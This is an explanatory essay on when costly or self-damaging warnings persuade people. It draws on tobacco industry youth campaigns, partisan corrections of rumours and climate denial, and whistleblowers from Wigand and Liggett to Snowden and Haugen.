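In a related tactic called stealing thunder, lawyers reveal bad news about their own side before their opponents can. In a 1993 study by Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle, mock jurors were less inclined to think a defendant guilty when his own lawyer mentioned his earlier convictions first than when the prosecutor revealed them. This shows that disclosure helps when the news will come out anyway, but not that it is better than silence.

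Ten years later, Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams found that the tactic's benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the defence had used it on them. The jurors had heard the same damaging facts, but now had another explanation for the defence lawyer's candour.

A minor concession is weak evidence of honesty because dishonest speakers would often make it too. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a salesman is honest. If 80% of honest salesmen and 60% of dishonest ones would admit that a car has a scratched door, hearing the admission should raise her trust only to 57%. If 30% of honest salesmen and 2% of dishonest ones would admit that the brakes are failing, that admission should raise it to 94%. These figures are invented, but real concessions are often as minor as the scratched door. Avis gave up little by saying that it was smaller than its main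 competitor, because customers could easily find that out. Even a damaging admission lends little support to the claims made alongside it, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Williamson*.

### The tobacco companies' youth campaigns

In the 1980s, American cigarette companies began running programmes that discouraged young people from smoking. The best known was "Think. Don't Smoke", which Philip Morris ran on national television from 1998 to 2002. Teenagers in the advertisements explained why they had decided not to smoke. Most smokers start young, so the company seemed to be paying to lose future customers.

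The companies' documents, which lawsuits made public in the 1990s, point to other motives. In 2002 Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz reported that the industry started the programmes to prevent legislation and used them around the world to fight taxes, smoke-free laws and limits on marketing. The programmes presented smoking as an adult choice and didn't discuss its health risks. According to Youth Today's *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs* (2002), Philip Morris's own criteria for success included a "reduction in legislation introduced and passed restricting or banning our sales". So a company that wanted only to protect its sales would have had good reason to run the same advertisements.

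Researchers often compared Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign with "truth", which the American Legacy Foundation launched in 2000. The foundation was created under a 1998 legal settlement with the tobacco companies, and its advertisements attacked them for misleading young people. *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis, Yarsevich et al., 2002), which the foundation published, found that 66% of 12- to 17-year-olds could recall a specific "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisement and 75% a "truth" one. The Philip Morris advertisements appealed less to smokers and to teenagers open to smoking than to those who had firmly decided against it.

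*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) analyzed two national telephone surveys and found that teenagers who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements were more open to smoking. But teenagers who were already curious about cigarettes may have noticed the advertisements more, and Cheryl Healton, a coauthor, ran the foundation behind the rival campaign.

Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, followed 16,327 students through three surveys between 2000 and 2002. Among students who had not intended to smoke soon, those who often recalled "Think. Don't Smoke" had 76% higher odds of later intending to than those who rarely recalled it. But frequent recall was not associated with the other four measures of intention or with starting to smoke, and low-risk students who often recalled the campaign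 had somewhat stronger views against smoking. One of the four researchers worked for the foundation.

A larger study, *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising on youth smoking-related beliefs* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006), measured exposure by television ratings rather than memory. It matched ratings in 75 media markets with surveys of 103,172 students. The companies' advertisements for young people had little relation to smoking. But among students in grades 10 and 12, each additional viewing of the advertisements aimed at parents in the previous four months was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month (95% confidence interval 4% to 19%). If 20% of a group smoked, one more viewing would be associated with a rate of about 22%. Wakefield and colleagues controlled for many differences between students and places,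 but they couldn't assign the advertisements at random.

A randomised experiment gave a milder result. Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues (2006), in *Industry sponsored anti-smoking ads and adolescent reactance*, showed 832 pupils at a Californian high school five advertisements each, which were tobacco companies' prevention advertisements, the foundation's, or ones about drunk driving. Pupils rated the companies' advertisements less favourably than the foundation's, and intentions to smoke were the same across the three groups. But pupils who saw the companies' advertisements ended up with a better opinion of tobacco companies. Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2009), in *Sustaining 'truth'*, found a matching association in eight national surveys of 35,074 teenagers.

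The evidence that the campaigns increased smoking is therefore mixed, but there is good evidence that they improved the companies' image without reducing smoking. People who knew about the documents read the campaigns as strategy. Brian Flay, who worked on the Wakefield study, told RT Magazine that the companies' aim was to get customers. According to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*, the head of Philip Morris's prevention programmes had testified at a trial that the programmes aimed to delay smoking. Teenagers who saw only the advertisements seem to have been less suspicious, which is consistent with Campbell and Kirmani's results for motives that are hard to see. The foundation's "truth" campaign made the motive explicit. Low-risk students who often recalled it had more than twice the odds of thinking that cigarette companies try to get young people to smoke,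 compared with those who rarely recalled it.

### What makes people less suspicious

Experiments have found that people are less suspicious when no gain is visible. Gap kept its moral credit when nobody mentioned its profit, and the resort owner did better when he didn't advertise the clean beach. But hiding a gain is risky, and Hafenbrädl's results for the drug company suggest that disclosing it also works.

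Hafenbrädl also tested an unrecoverable loss on a small scale, in a game with real money. Each of 1,522 people had 30 cents and could send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the stranger decided how much to return, so sending more meant trusting the stranger more. Before the game, the strangers had a chance to give a bonus to charity, and some who refused were then offered a larger bonus if they donated after all. The table shows how much more or less people sent once they learned what the stranger had done.

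| What people learned about the stranger | Change in the amount sent (cents) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a donation | +1.1 |
| He donated without extra payment | +0.9 |
| He donated only for the larger bonus, and admitted it | −2.6 |
| He refused to donate | −4.6 |
| He donated only for the larger bonus, and mentioned only the donation | −5.6 |

People trusted a stranger who had donated money far more than one who had secretly been paid back, but no more than a stranger they knew nothing about. Similarly, reluctant speakers have generally been no more persuasive than neutral ones. The donors may also have seemed calculating, because they knew about the game before they chose whether to donate. Nobody seems to have varied how much a company irrecoverably loses and then measured whether people believe its warning. The closest test is Quek's, in which large sunk costs made a country's threats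 more credible.

The evidence that third-party verification helps is partial. In the laboratory, a threat of verification helped people learn from experts whose interests differed from theirs. In 2006 Yeosun Yoon, Zeynep Gürhan-Canli and Norbert Schwarz found that good works by a company with a bad reputation could damage its image when the cause was closely tied to its business, as when a tobacco firm supports cancer research, especially if people heard about them from the company itself. That study tested the effect of who delivers the news, but it didn't test outside verification. An experimenter could do so by telling participants that a company had withdrawn a product as dangerous, and telling only some of them that independent scientists had confirmed the danger and auditors the lost sales. Auditors would matter because the public usually can't see whether a company has lost anything,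 as with the tobacco advertisements.

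## Does a costly warning persuade people whose side it threatens?

A costly warning usually moves the people it threatens at least a little towards the speaker's view. In politics, it tends to work best when the speaker belongs to their side. Researchers disagree about whether these people resist as much as they do because they are protecting their standing in a group or because they started with different beliefs and judged the speaker accordingly.

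The students who read about the lawyer and the river had no stake in the town. Liggett's admission in 1997 hurt the company, but a tobacco farmer who believed it also had to think worse of his own work and perhaps quarrel with his neighbours.

### Judging experts by their conclusions

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studied identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence in a way that protects one's standing in a valued group. In a 2012 essay he imagined a barber in rural South Carolina. The barber's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but he could lose his livelihood if he asked his customers to sign a petition for action on it. So he has a good reason to doubt the science whether or not it is right, even if he isn't aware of that reason.

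Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested part of this idea on about 1,500 Americans in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*. They invented a climate scientist with a doctorate from one leading university, a professorship at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Participants read an extract from his book, which either warned of dangerous global warming or played the danger down. When he warned of danger, 88% of "egalitarian communitarians", who dislike inequality and want society to look after its members, agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. Among "hierarchical individualists", who respect authority and dislike the regulation of business, 23% agreed. When he played the danger down, the hierarchical individualists were more likely to agree. The researchers found similar splits over nuclear waste and carrying concealed handguns.

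The scientist's credentials never changed, so participants must have judged his expertise partly by his conclusion. People threatened by a warning may therefore decide that the person giving it doesn't know his subject. But the experiment measured how participants rated the scientist, not whether he changed their opinions about the climate.

*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) was an experiment that measured 1,500 Americans' opinions of a new vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. States were then arguing about whether to require it for school enrolment. People with opposing values already disagreed about the vaccine's safety, and they disagreed more after reading balanced arguments for and against it.

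Other participants read the arguments under the names of invented experts, whose photographs and book titles hinted at their values. The two groups moved further apart when each expert took the side his apparent values suggested, and closer together when the experts swapped sides, so that readers heard the unwelcome argument from someone who seemed to share their outlook. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a summary by Kahan's research group, concludes that people of every outlook tended to credit those they recognised as experts, even against their own leanings.

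So Kahan's theory implies that threatened people will still listen to warnings from speakers who share their values. It also applies only once a belief has become a sign of group membership. Americans had accepted a vaccine against hepatitis B, another sexually transmitted virus, with little cultural conflict. A warning about a danger that hasn't divided the parties should meet less resistance of this kind.

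### Politicians who contradict their own party

Politicians who break with their party give something up, and they belong to the same party as the people who least want to hear them. Baum and Groeling (2008), in *Shot by the Messenger*, tested how much each factor matters. They showed 1,610 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a news video about government surveillance and an article about the war in Iraq. In both, members of Congress either praised or criticised the Republican president, George W. Bush. The students then said whether they approved of his handling of national security.

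Independents are the best guide to whether a message persuades more when it hurts the speaker's own party, because they belong to neither party. Baum and Groeling found that independents were about 14 percentage points less likely to disapprove of Bush after hearing praise from Democrats than after hearing criticism from Republicans, both of which hurt the speaker's own party. They found little difference between the effects of praise from Republicans and criticism from Democrats, which did not hurt the speaker's party.

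Students who supported a party mostly followed their own side. Republican students were nearly 22 points less likely to disapprove of Bush after praise from Republicans than after criticism from them. For Democrats, the same difference was 6 points and could be due to chance. Republican students were also about 12 points more likely to disapprove after criticism from Republicans than after criticism from Democrats, but that result was only marginally significant. So members of the threatened side did listen to a critic from their own ranks, but he had two advantages, because he was one of them and he was speaking against his own interests.

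The comparison is imperfect because the video clips differed in more than the speaker's party. Baum and Groeling found so little real praise from Democrats that they presented remarks by Charles Grassley, a Republican senator, as those of a little-known Democrat. They had more control over the network comparison, because they could show the same story under the name of CNN or Fox News. Students had a 47% chance of disapproving of Bush after seeing praise on a network they thought liberal, and a 77% chance after seeing criticism on one they thought conservative. Praise on a conservative network and criticism on a liberal one had about equal effects.

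Howell and Kriner (2007) similarly found that speeches had the most influence when the speaker was like-minded or was plainly acting against his own interests. They compared more than 5,000 congressional speeches about Iraq with trends in support for the war, and ran three survey experiments.

### The "death panel" rumour

Presidential approval is a loose measure of persuasion because it doesn't show whether people accepted any particular claim. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, studied the false rumour, spread by opponents of President Obama's health care reform in 2009, that government "death panels" would decide which patients deserved care. The bill in fact allowed Medicare to pay doctors for voluntary conversations about end-of-life care.

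In May 2010 Berinsky randomly assigned about 1,600 Americans to read no article or one of four. One article contained only the rumour, and another added a correction citing non-partisan bodies such as the American Medical Association. The other two also added a quotation, either from Senator John Isakson, a Republican who called the rumour "nuts", or from Earl Blumenauer, a Democratic congressman who called it a lie. In a separate check with 1,354 people, Berinsky found that readers thought the two quotations equally strong.

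The table shows how many people rejected the claim that the law required elderly patients to discuss options such as euthanasia with officials. The party figures come from *Appendices for Rumors and Health Care Reform* and cover only respondents who passed two checks that they were reading carefully.

| Respondents | No article | Rumour only | Non-partisan correction | Plus Republican | Plus Democrat |
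|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 45% | 57% | 58% | 54% |
| Attentive | 57% | 46% | 60% | 69% | 60% |
| Attentive Republicans | 50% | 25% | 39% | 61% | 49% |
| Attentive Democrats | 68% | 67% | 68% | 85% | 78% |

Across the whole sample, the three corrections worked about equally well. Isakson's words worked better only among people who read closely enough to notice who was speaking. The difference was largest among Republicans, who rejected the rumour about 22 percentage points more often after reading his words than after reading the non-partisan correction alone. He seems to have persuaded mainly people who were unsure. Among Republicans who read only the rumour, 42% were unsure and 33% believed it. Among those who also read Isakson's words, 12% were unsure and 27% believed it.

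Isakson also did well with Democrats, which Berinsky took as evidence that people were not just following their own party's leaders. On this question, the difference between Isakson and Blumenauer among Democrats could be due to chance. On a similar question, about whether the law created death panels, the difference was larger and statistically significant (86% against 67%).

But Isakson had no advantage among Republicans on that second question, where 44% rejected the rumour whichever politician had denied it. With about 70 Republicans per article, such results will vary a lot by chance. Isakson also wasn't simply speaking against his interests. The article mentioned that he had co-sponsored a similar measure in the previous Congress, so a careful reader could have concluded that he was defending his own idea.

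Correcting the rumour also did less to raise support for the law. Among attentive respondents, 42% supported it after reading only the rumour, 48% after also reading Isakson's correction, and 37% after also reading Blumenauer's. The difference between 42% and 48% could be chance. The differences between corrections had shrunk by the following week.

### When a neutral expert isn't neutral

Reluctant speakers have generally been no more persuasive than neutral ones, but the experiments with threatened audiences suggest an exception. A speaker counts as neutral only if the audience thinks so. Berinsky cites a 2009 survey in which 69% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in AARP, the lobby for older Americans, to recommend the right thing on health care, compared with 43% of Republicans. A Republican who thinks AARP leans left would see a correction from it as a partisan message.

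Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs had 1,338 Americans read a statement by Senator James Inhofe, a Republican, denying that people cause global warming. Some also read a correction citing the scientific consensus, which came from scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. The wording was nearly identical in each case. In The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they* (2018), they reported that Republicans and independents were most persuaded when the correction came from Republicans. The advantage over scientists was largest, at up to 15%, when people were asked how serious climate change is. Democrats also agreed with the science more after a correction from Republicans than after one from Democrats.

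An earlier pilot study by the same researchers, with 969 people, had results more favorable to scientists. The table shows average agreement, on a scale of 1 to 10, that climate change is happening.

| Readers | Denial only | Corrected by scientists | Corrected by Democrats | Corrected by Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 6.39 | 7.20 | 6.51 | 7.61 |
| Independents | 7.62 | 8.59 | 7.56 | 8.17 |
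| Democrats | 8.71 | 8.88 | 8.64 | 8.90 |

Republican politicians did best among Republican readers, but their lead over scientists was small enough to be due to chance. Scientists did better among independents. The main study is the better test because the wording of the corrections differed in the pilot, but the pilot still suggests that an insider's advantage over a neutral expert is modest and may be limited to the insider's own side.

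In the UConn Today article *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, Benegal and Scruggs suggested that Republicans were more persuasive because such statements could hurt them. Speaking out can be risky. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. But neither study tested this explanation by telling only some readers about the risk, so the results could also come from surprise, or from Republicans' trust in fellow Republicans.

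Other evidence is less favourable. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) compared corrections on COVID-19, climate change and vaccines. Corrections that cited a scientific consensus and had the backing of the reader's own party reduced false beliefs no more than ordinary corrections did.

In a field test that Matthew Goldberg and colleagues reported in 2021, a month-long advertising campaign showed online videos about climate change to Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included Inglis, a retired Air Force general and an evangelical climate scientist. Surveys of 1,600 people indicated that the campaign raised by several percentage points Republicans' understanding that climate change is happening, is caused by people and does harm. That is a respectable gain for advertisements people could ignore.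 But the campaign had no version with Democrats or unfamiliar scientists, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the choice of speakers.

### The insider and the traitor

People are less offended by criticism of their group when they think an insider wrote it. The Australian psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues showed this in a 2002 paper, *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, in which participants read criticism of their own group attributed to either an insider or an outsider.

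Greater knowledge of the group doesn't seem to explain why people accept criticism more readily from insiders than from outsiders. In a 2004 study with Armin Imani, Hornsey found that Australians were no more tolerant of a foreign critic who had lived in Australia than of one who had not. People accepted an insider's criticism because they thought he meant it constructively. This fits Petty and colleagues' finding that readers trusted writers who argued against their own group no more than loyal ones. Insiders gain from criticizing their group only if listeners believe they still care about it.

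In other experiments by Hornsey and colleagues, insiders who criticised their group but didn't seem attached to it did about as badly as outsiders. People who identified strongly with the group also thought less of an insider who criticised it in front of outsiders. Inglis's voters may have reacted similarly.

This is a problem for a company that warns about its own industry. Suppose a chemical manufacturer tells its competitors at a trade meeting that a common solvent is dangerous. They may resent it, but they can treat it as a colleague's advice. If it tells Congress the same thing, competitors may consider it disloyal, while the public may find it more believable because the warning goes against the company's interests. No experiment seems to have tested both audiences at once, but Hornsey's results suggest that a warning can seem hostile to insiders for the same reason it seems sincere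 to outsiders.

### Bias or different starting points?

In a 2020 paper, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that experiments like Kahan's often can't show that people bend the facts to suit their group, even though his results look like evidence of it. When researchers change a scientist's conclusion, they change both whether it suits the reader's group and whether it fits what the reader already believes. Even a reader with no group loyalty should doubt a stranger who contradicts most of what she thinks she knows.

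Bayes' rule shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of dangerous warming at 10% and a believer puts it at 90%. Both think there is a 50% chance that a certain scientist is a real expert. They agree that real experts are right 90% of the time and that anyone else is right half of the time. The scientist then says that the danger is real. If *p* is the reader's prior belief in the danger, a real expert would say this with probability

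*e* = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*),

which is 0.18 for the sceptic and 0.82 for the believer. Anyone else would say it with probability 0.5. The chance that the scientist is a real expert is then *e* / (*e* + 0.5), or 26% for the sceptic and 62% for the believer.

These invented readers disagree about the scientist's expertise almost as much as Kahan's participants did, though neither of them is protecting anything. The warning also persuades the sceptic a little. She expects to hear it 70% of the time if the danger is real and 30% if it is not, so her belief in the danger rises from 10% to about 21%. The believer's rises from 90% to about 95%. A listener can think less of a speaker because of his warning and still be somewhat persuaded by it.

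In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock analysed many survey experiments in which people read arguments or evidence about political issues. Supporters and opponents generally moved in the same direction, by small and similar amounts, so they disagreed about as much afterwards as before. A politician's warning contains both information and a cue about which side a group is on. Coppock limits his claim to information, and accepts that such cues can push opposing groups apart.

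The same question arises in a dispute about climate messages. Van der Linden (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion*, wrote that Kahan's theory implies that telling the public about the scientific consensus will only deepen the divide, and that this has mostly not happened. He is a leading advocate of such messages, but a 2024 experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries supports him. The consensus message corrected people's estimates of how much scientists agree, more so among people on the right and those who distrusted climate scientists. But it raised belief in climate change only slightly and did not directly increase support for public action.

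Partisan conflict can still weaken such messages. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change*, by Toby Bolsen and James Druckman, reports that party identity can limit the effect of a consensus statement among Republicans who know a lot about politics. Accusations that the science was political were a bigger problem, undermining the statement for nearly all partisans. In a 2023 study of 24 policy issues, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that people's own party leaders often influenced them more than arguments did, but a leader's opposing view didn't make them less receptive to the arguments. If that holds for warnings, a party leader who dismisses one may cancel its effect on supporters without making them less receptive to the evidence.

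Honest updating from different starting points therefore better explains why threatened people so rarely move away from a warning, and why Republicans moved towards the science when scientists corrected Inhofe. Identity protection better explains why people judge the same criticism differently depending on who else is listening, since the audience has little bearing on whether the criticism is true. It can also explain why balanced arguments drove people further apart over the HPV vaccine. Kahan can also argue that group loyalty may have shaped people's starting beliefs, and experiments that begin with those beliefs already formed can't rule that out.

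In the experiments on politicians, readers had to guess the cost from the speaker's party. Researchers could learn more by first asking people what they believe, then giving them all the same warning from a member of their own side and telling only some of them what the speaker lost by speaking out.

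## How much have whistleblowers and industry defectors changed opinion and policy?

Whistleblowers and industry defectors have helped bring about some large policy changes, mostly by giving documents and testimony to officials who could act on them. They have changed public opinion less, and opinion has sometimes moved away from what they wanted.

Many whistleblowers and industry defectors lost jobs and friends, whereas researchers invented most of the speakers in the experiments. But the influence of real defectors is much harder to measure. Baum and Groeling could show students the same news story under the name of CNN or Fox News, but nobody can observe how the 1990s would have gone without a particular tobacco scientist. Defectors usually arrive with internal documents, lawsuits and months of news coverage, any of which might have changed minds without them. The famous cases are also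 a biased sample, because people tend to forget warnings that led to nothing.

### Leaked papers and a fired scientist

In 1994, the year tobacco executives told Congress that smoking was not addictive, someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) about 4,000 pages from the files of Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest American cigarette maker. PBS identifies the leaker as Merrell Williams, a paralegal and ailing smoker whom one of the company's law firms had hired to help catalogue the papers.

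According to UCSF, the papers were mainly scientific studies of nicotine addiction and other health effects of smoking. Brown & Williamson sued to remove them from the university's library, but the court ruled that the public should have access, and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal. In July 1995 the medical journal JAMA published *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, which introduced a series of articles on how the industry had tried to avoid lawsuits and had manipulated research.

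The first readers did not know who had sent the documents, so they had to judge them by their contents, and the leaker's sacrifice can't have persuaded them. Williams, the leaker, still faced litigation for copying the documents, and the UCSF Tobacco Control Archives hold papers from the case.

The second Brown & Williamson insider, Jeffrey Wigand, went public under his own name. The company had hired him, a biochemist, to help develop a safer cigarette, and he ran its research until it fired him in 1993. According to PBS, he met secretly with David Kessler, head of the Food and Drug Administration, and explained how the industry altered nicotine to make it stronger. In 1995 he gave an interview to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. CBS News later recounted that the network held it back because its lawyers feared a multibillion-dollar lawsuit for interfering with his confidentiality agreement.

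That November, Wigand testified in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. The Wall Street Journal published his sealed testimony on 26 January 1996, and CBS then broadcast the interview. According to *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* in the Los Angeles Times, his main charges were that the company's former chairman had lied to Congress about nicotine and that its lawyers had repeatedly concealed damaging research. The lawyers denied that the chairman had lied.

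A sceptic could attribute Wigand's testimony to a grudge, since Brown & Williamson had fired him. The company also attacked his character, though the *Wall Street Journal* found "scant evidence" for its accusations, according to a *60 Minutes* transcript in the Congressional Record (1996). By then, anyone who doubted him could check his account against the leaked papers.

PBS calls his testimony the most important evidence to emerge from inside the industry. But he gave it in a lawsuit that Mississippi had already started, so it improved the state's chances of winning but did not prompt the suit. Public opinion about the danger of smoking could not change much, because most Americans already accepted that smoking causes cancer.

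### The company that broke ranks

Liggett is the closest precedent for a company, rather than a person, speaking against its own industry, and it did so twice. In March 1996 it settled with five states and with the lawyers in a nationwide class action. According to Frontline's *1996*, it agreed to pay $5 million over ten years and up to 7.5% of its pretax profits for up to 25 years. It also accepted advertising limits, including no cartoon characters and no billboards within 1,000 feet of schools. Liggett itself described the deal as a low-risk way to protect itself from legal costs, the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported, and the settlement would lapse if other tobacco companies fought the lawsuits and won.

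Liggett's 1997 promise to pay a quarter of its pretax profits was a weak signal despite the size of the share, because the company had less than 2% of the market and earned little. The Los Angeles Times put its profits for the previous year at about $8 million, and at that level it would pay about $2 million a year. Frontline reported a pretax loss of $14.6 million for 1996, in which case it would pay nothing.

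In return, the 1997 settlement removed Liggett from the lawsuits of 18 more states and about 20 class actions. The states also promised some help to any tobacco company that merged with Liggett, such as not having to post a bond when appealing against a judgment. Rivals suggested that Liggett's head, Bennett LeBow, was trying to attract a partner. He had already used the 1996 deal in a failed attempt to take over the much larger RJR Nabisco. The Los Angeles Times thought the benefits to a partner were limited. Liggett later gained a cost advantage over its larger competitors because the 1998 national settlement treated it more favourably.

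Rivals also released LeBow's 1993 testimony that he did not believe tobacco was addictive and did not know whether smoking caused lung cancer. He had apparently said what suited his company both times, so his word alone was weak evidence.

The states also wanted evidence, so Liggett agreed to hand over its internal documents, including some that it could have kept confidential, and to offer its employees as witnesses. Minnesota's attorney general compared the deal to arresting a street dealer in order to reach a drug cartel. The same day, the four larger companies obtained a court order to stop Liggett from releasing papers that they considered confidential. Tobacco shares also fell, presumably because investors learned that the states would soon have better evidence, rather than because they learned anything new about smoking.

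Philip Morris, the market leader, said the deal changed nothing. Three months later, on 20 June 1997, the industry agreed to a national settlement with the states, which also freed Wigand from the lawsuits against him. The agreement needed legislation that Congress did not pass. In November 1998 the four largest companies signed a different settlement with 46 states, accepting limits on their marketing and agreeing to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years.

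Liggett's defection probably helped the states, but they also had Wigand, the Brown & Williamson papers and lawsuits in more than 20 states. Nobody can say whether the other companies would have settled without Liggett. Its example didn't lead them to make the same admission quickly. Philip Morris conceded only in 2000 that nicotine is addictive, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018).

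### Advertising the industry's secrets

The "truth" campaign, which grew out of the 1998 settlement, used the tobacco companies' own documents. Teenagers could react to an incriminating memo without knowing who had leaked it, so the campaign is evidence of the effect the industry's secrets could have without the defectors.

Researchers first found an association between the "truth" campaign and beliefs. Students in the study by Davis and colleagues who had seen the campaign were more likely to hold anti-smoking beliefs later, whether or not their initial beliefs had put them at high risk of smoking.

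*Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, a systematic review, summarises two further studies. In one, young adults in states with aggressive campaigns against the industry had 1.6 times the odds of believing that cigarette companies lie, compared with those in states without such campaigns. In the other, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues followed adolescents from 1997 to 2004 and estimated that the "truth" campaign may have prevented as many as 450,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004.

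That is a large effect on behaviour, which is harder to change than opinion. But the researchers could not assign the campaign at random, and the 1998 settlement also changed other things, such as how companies could market cigarettes.

*Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) tracked smoking during and after Florida's own "truth" campaign, using eight telephone surveys of about 1,800 young people each. Smoking fell during the campaign and was still falling in the first survey afterwards, in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 or older. This is consistent with an effect that fades once the advertisements stop, although the delay means something else may have caused the rise.

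### Who exposes corporate fraud?

The evidence on corporate fraud depends less on a few famous stories because researchers can count cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each one. The companies' own management or boards had revealed about a third of them. Employees exposed 17% of the rest, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, journalists 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, 7%.

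The best-known whistleblower was not always the first to expose a fraud. The press called Sherron Watkins the whistleblower at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. But Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing the fraud, because its reporting had already started the scandal.

Most employees who come forward suffer serious harm to their careers. Of those who gave their names, 82% (apparently 14 of 17 people) said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had to accept significantly different responsibilities. Many said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town, to escape harassment. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said Bingham would never get another job in corporate America. Auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client half of the time, compared with about 15% for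 auditors who had not exposed their client's fraud. None of the journalists who broke such a story lost status within a year, compared with 12% of similar colleagues.

These figures cover only people who spoke up, and those who expected worse treatment presumably kept quiet. The public could not have known what more than a third of the employees were risking, because those employees hid their identities.

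Some employees can also profit, because American law gives people who report fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. In health care, where the government is a major customer, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Three employees in the sample had already received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

Someone who stands to win $35 million isn't clearly speaking against his own interest, so a listener who judged honesty only by sacrifice should discount what he says. Yet Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits in health care than elsewhere, so the rewards don't seem to have produced many false accusations. This may be partly because informants are rewarded only if the government recovers money, which usually requires evidence that holds up. Officials who can check that evidence have less need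 to judge an informant's honesty by what he gave up.

Insiders also seem to strengthen regulators' cases. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared enforcement cases with and without an employee whistleblower. *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (ASU News, 2017) gives the estimates.

| Outcome | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
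|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the firm | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties for employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentence | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

Call and colleagues warned that a few very large cases could distort these figures. Their earlier draft, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), covered 1978 to 2012 and put the increase in firms' penalties at $77 million, more than three times the gap in the table. Whistleblowers may also be more likely to come forward when a fraud is worse. The researchers adjusted for many measures of severity, but they could not see whether investigators had used a particular whistleblower's information.

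In 135 of the 148 cases with a whistleblower, the whistleblower came forward after regulators had begun to investigate. So if whistleblowers raise penalties, they mostly do it by adding evidence to a case that officials have already opened, as Wigand did for Mississippi.

### Snowden and Haugen in the polls

Polls make it possible to separate a whistleblower's effects on public awareness, public opinion and the law, which people tend to merge when they talk about impact. People may hear about a disclosure without changing their opinions, and opinions may change without the law changing, or the law may change when opinions don't.

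In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Pew Research Center polls found that 50% of Americans approved of the government's collection of telephone and internet data that July and 44% disapproved. By January 2014, 40% approved and 53% disapproved (*Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public*, 2014). Approval among Democrats fell from 58% in June to 46% by January, even though a Democratic president was defending the programme. All of these polls came after the first leaks, so they don't measure any immediate effect.

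Public opinion of Snowden did not improve in the same period. In January 56% wanted the government to prosecute him, about as many as in June, and Americans were divided on whether the leak had served the public interest (45%) or harmed it (43%). So some Americans evidently turned against the programme without approving of Snowden. His sacrifice was highly visible, since he had fled the country to avoid prosecution, but it did not win most people over.

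Public attention was also limited. When President Obama announced reforms to the programme that month, half of the public heard nothing about them and another 41% heard only a little. Approval was the same in the nights before and after his speech.

More than a year later, in June 2015, Congress passed a law ending the bulk collection of telephone records. A federal appeals court had ruled the collection unlawful the month before.

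Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied internal documents before she left the company in 2021 and gave them to the Wall Street Journal. She revealed her identity on *60 Minutes* that October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. In her written statement (2021), she compared Facebook's secrecy with that of the tobacco companies and asked that outside researchers have full access to Facebook's data.

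Roughly half of Americans had heard at least some news about Haugen's allegations, but two-thirds had heard about an outage on Facebook's platforms in the same week, according to *The Steady Decline of the Facebook Brand in America* (Piacenza, 2021). The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of Facebook had also risen from 18% in early 2018 to 35%, so Haugen added to an existing trend.

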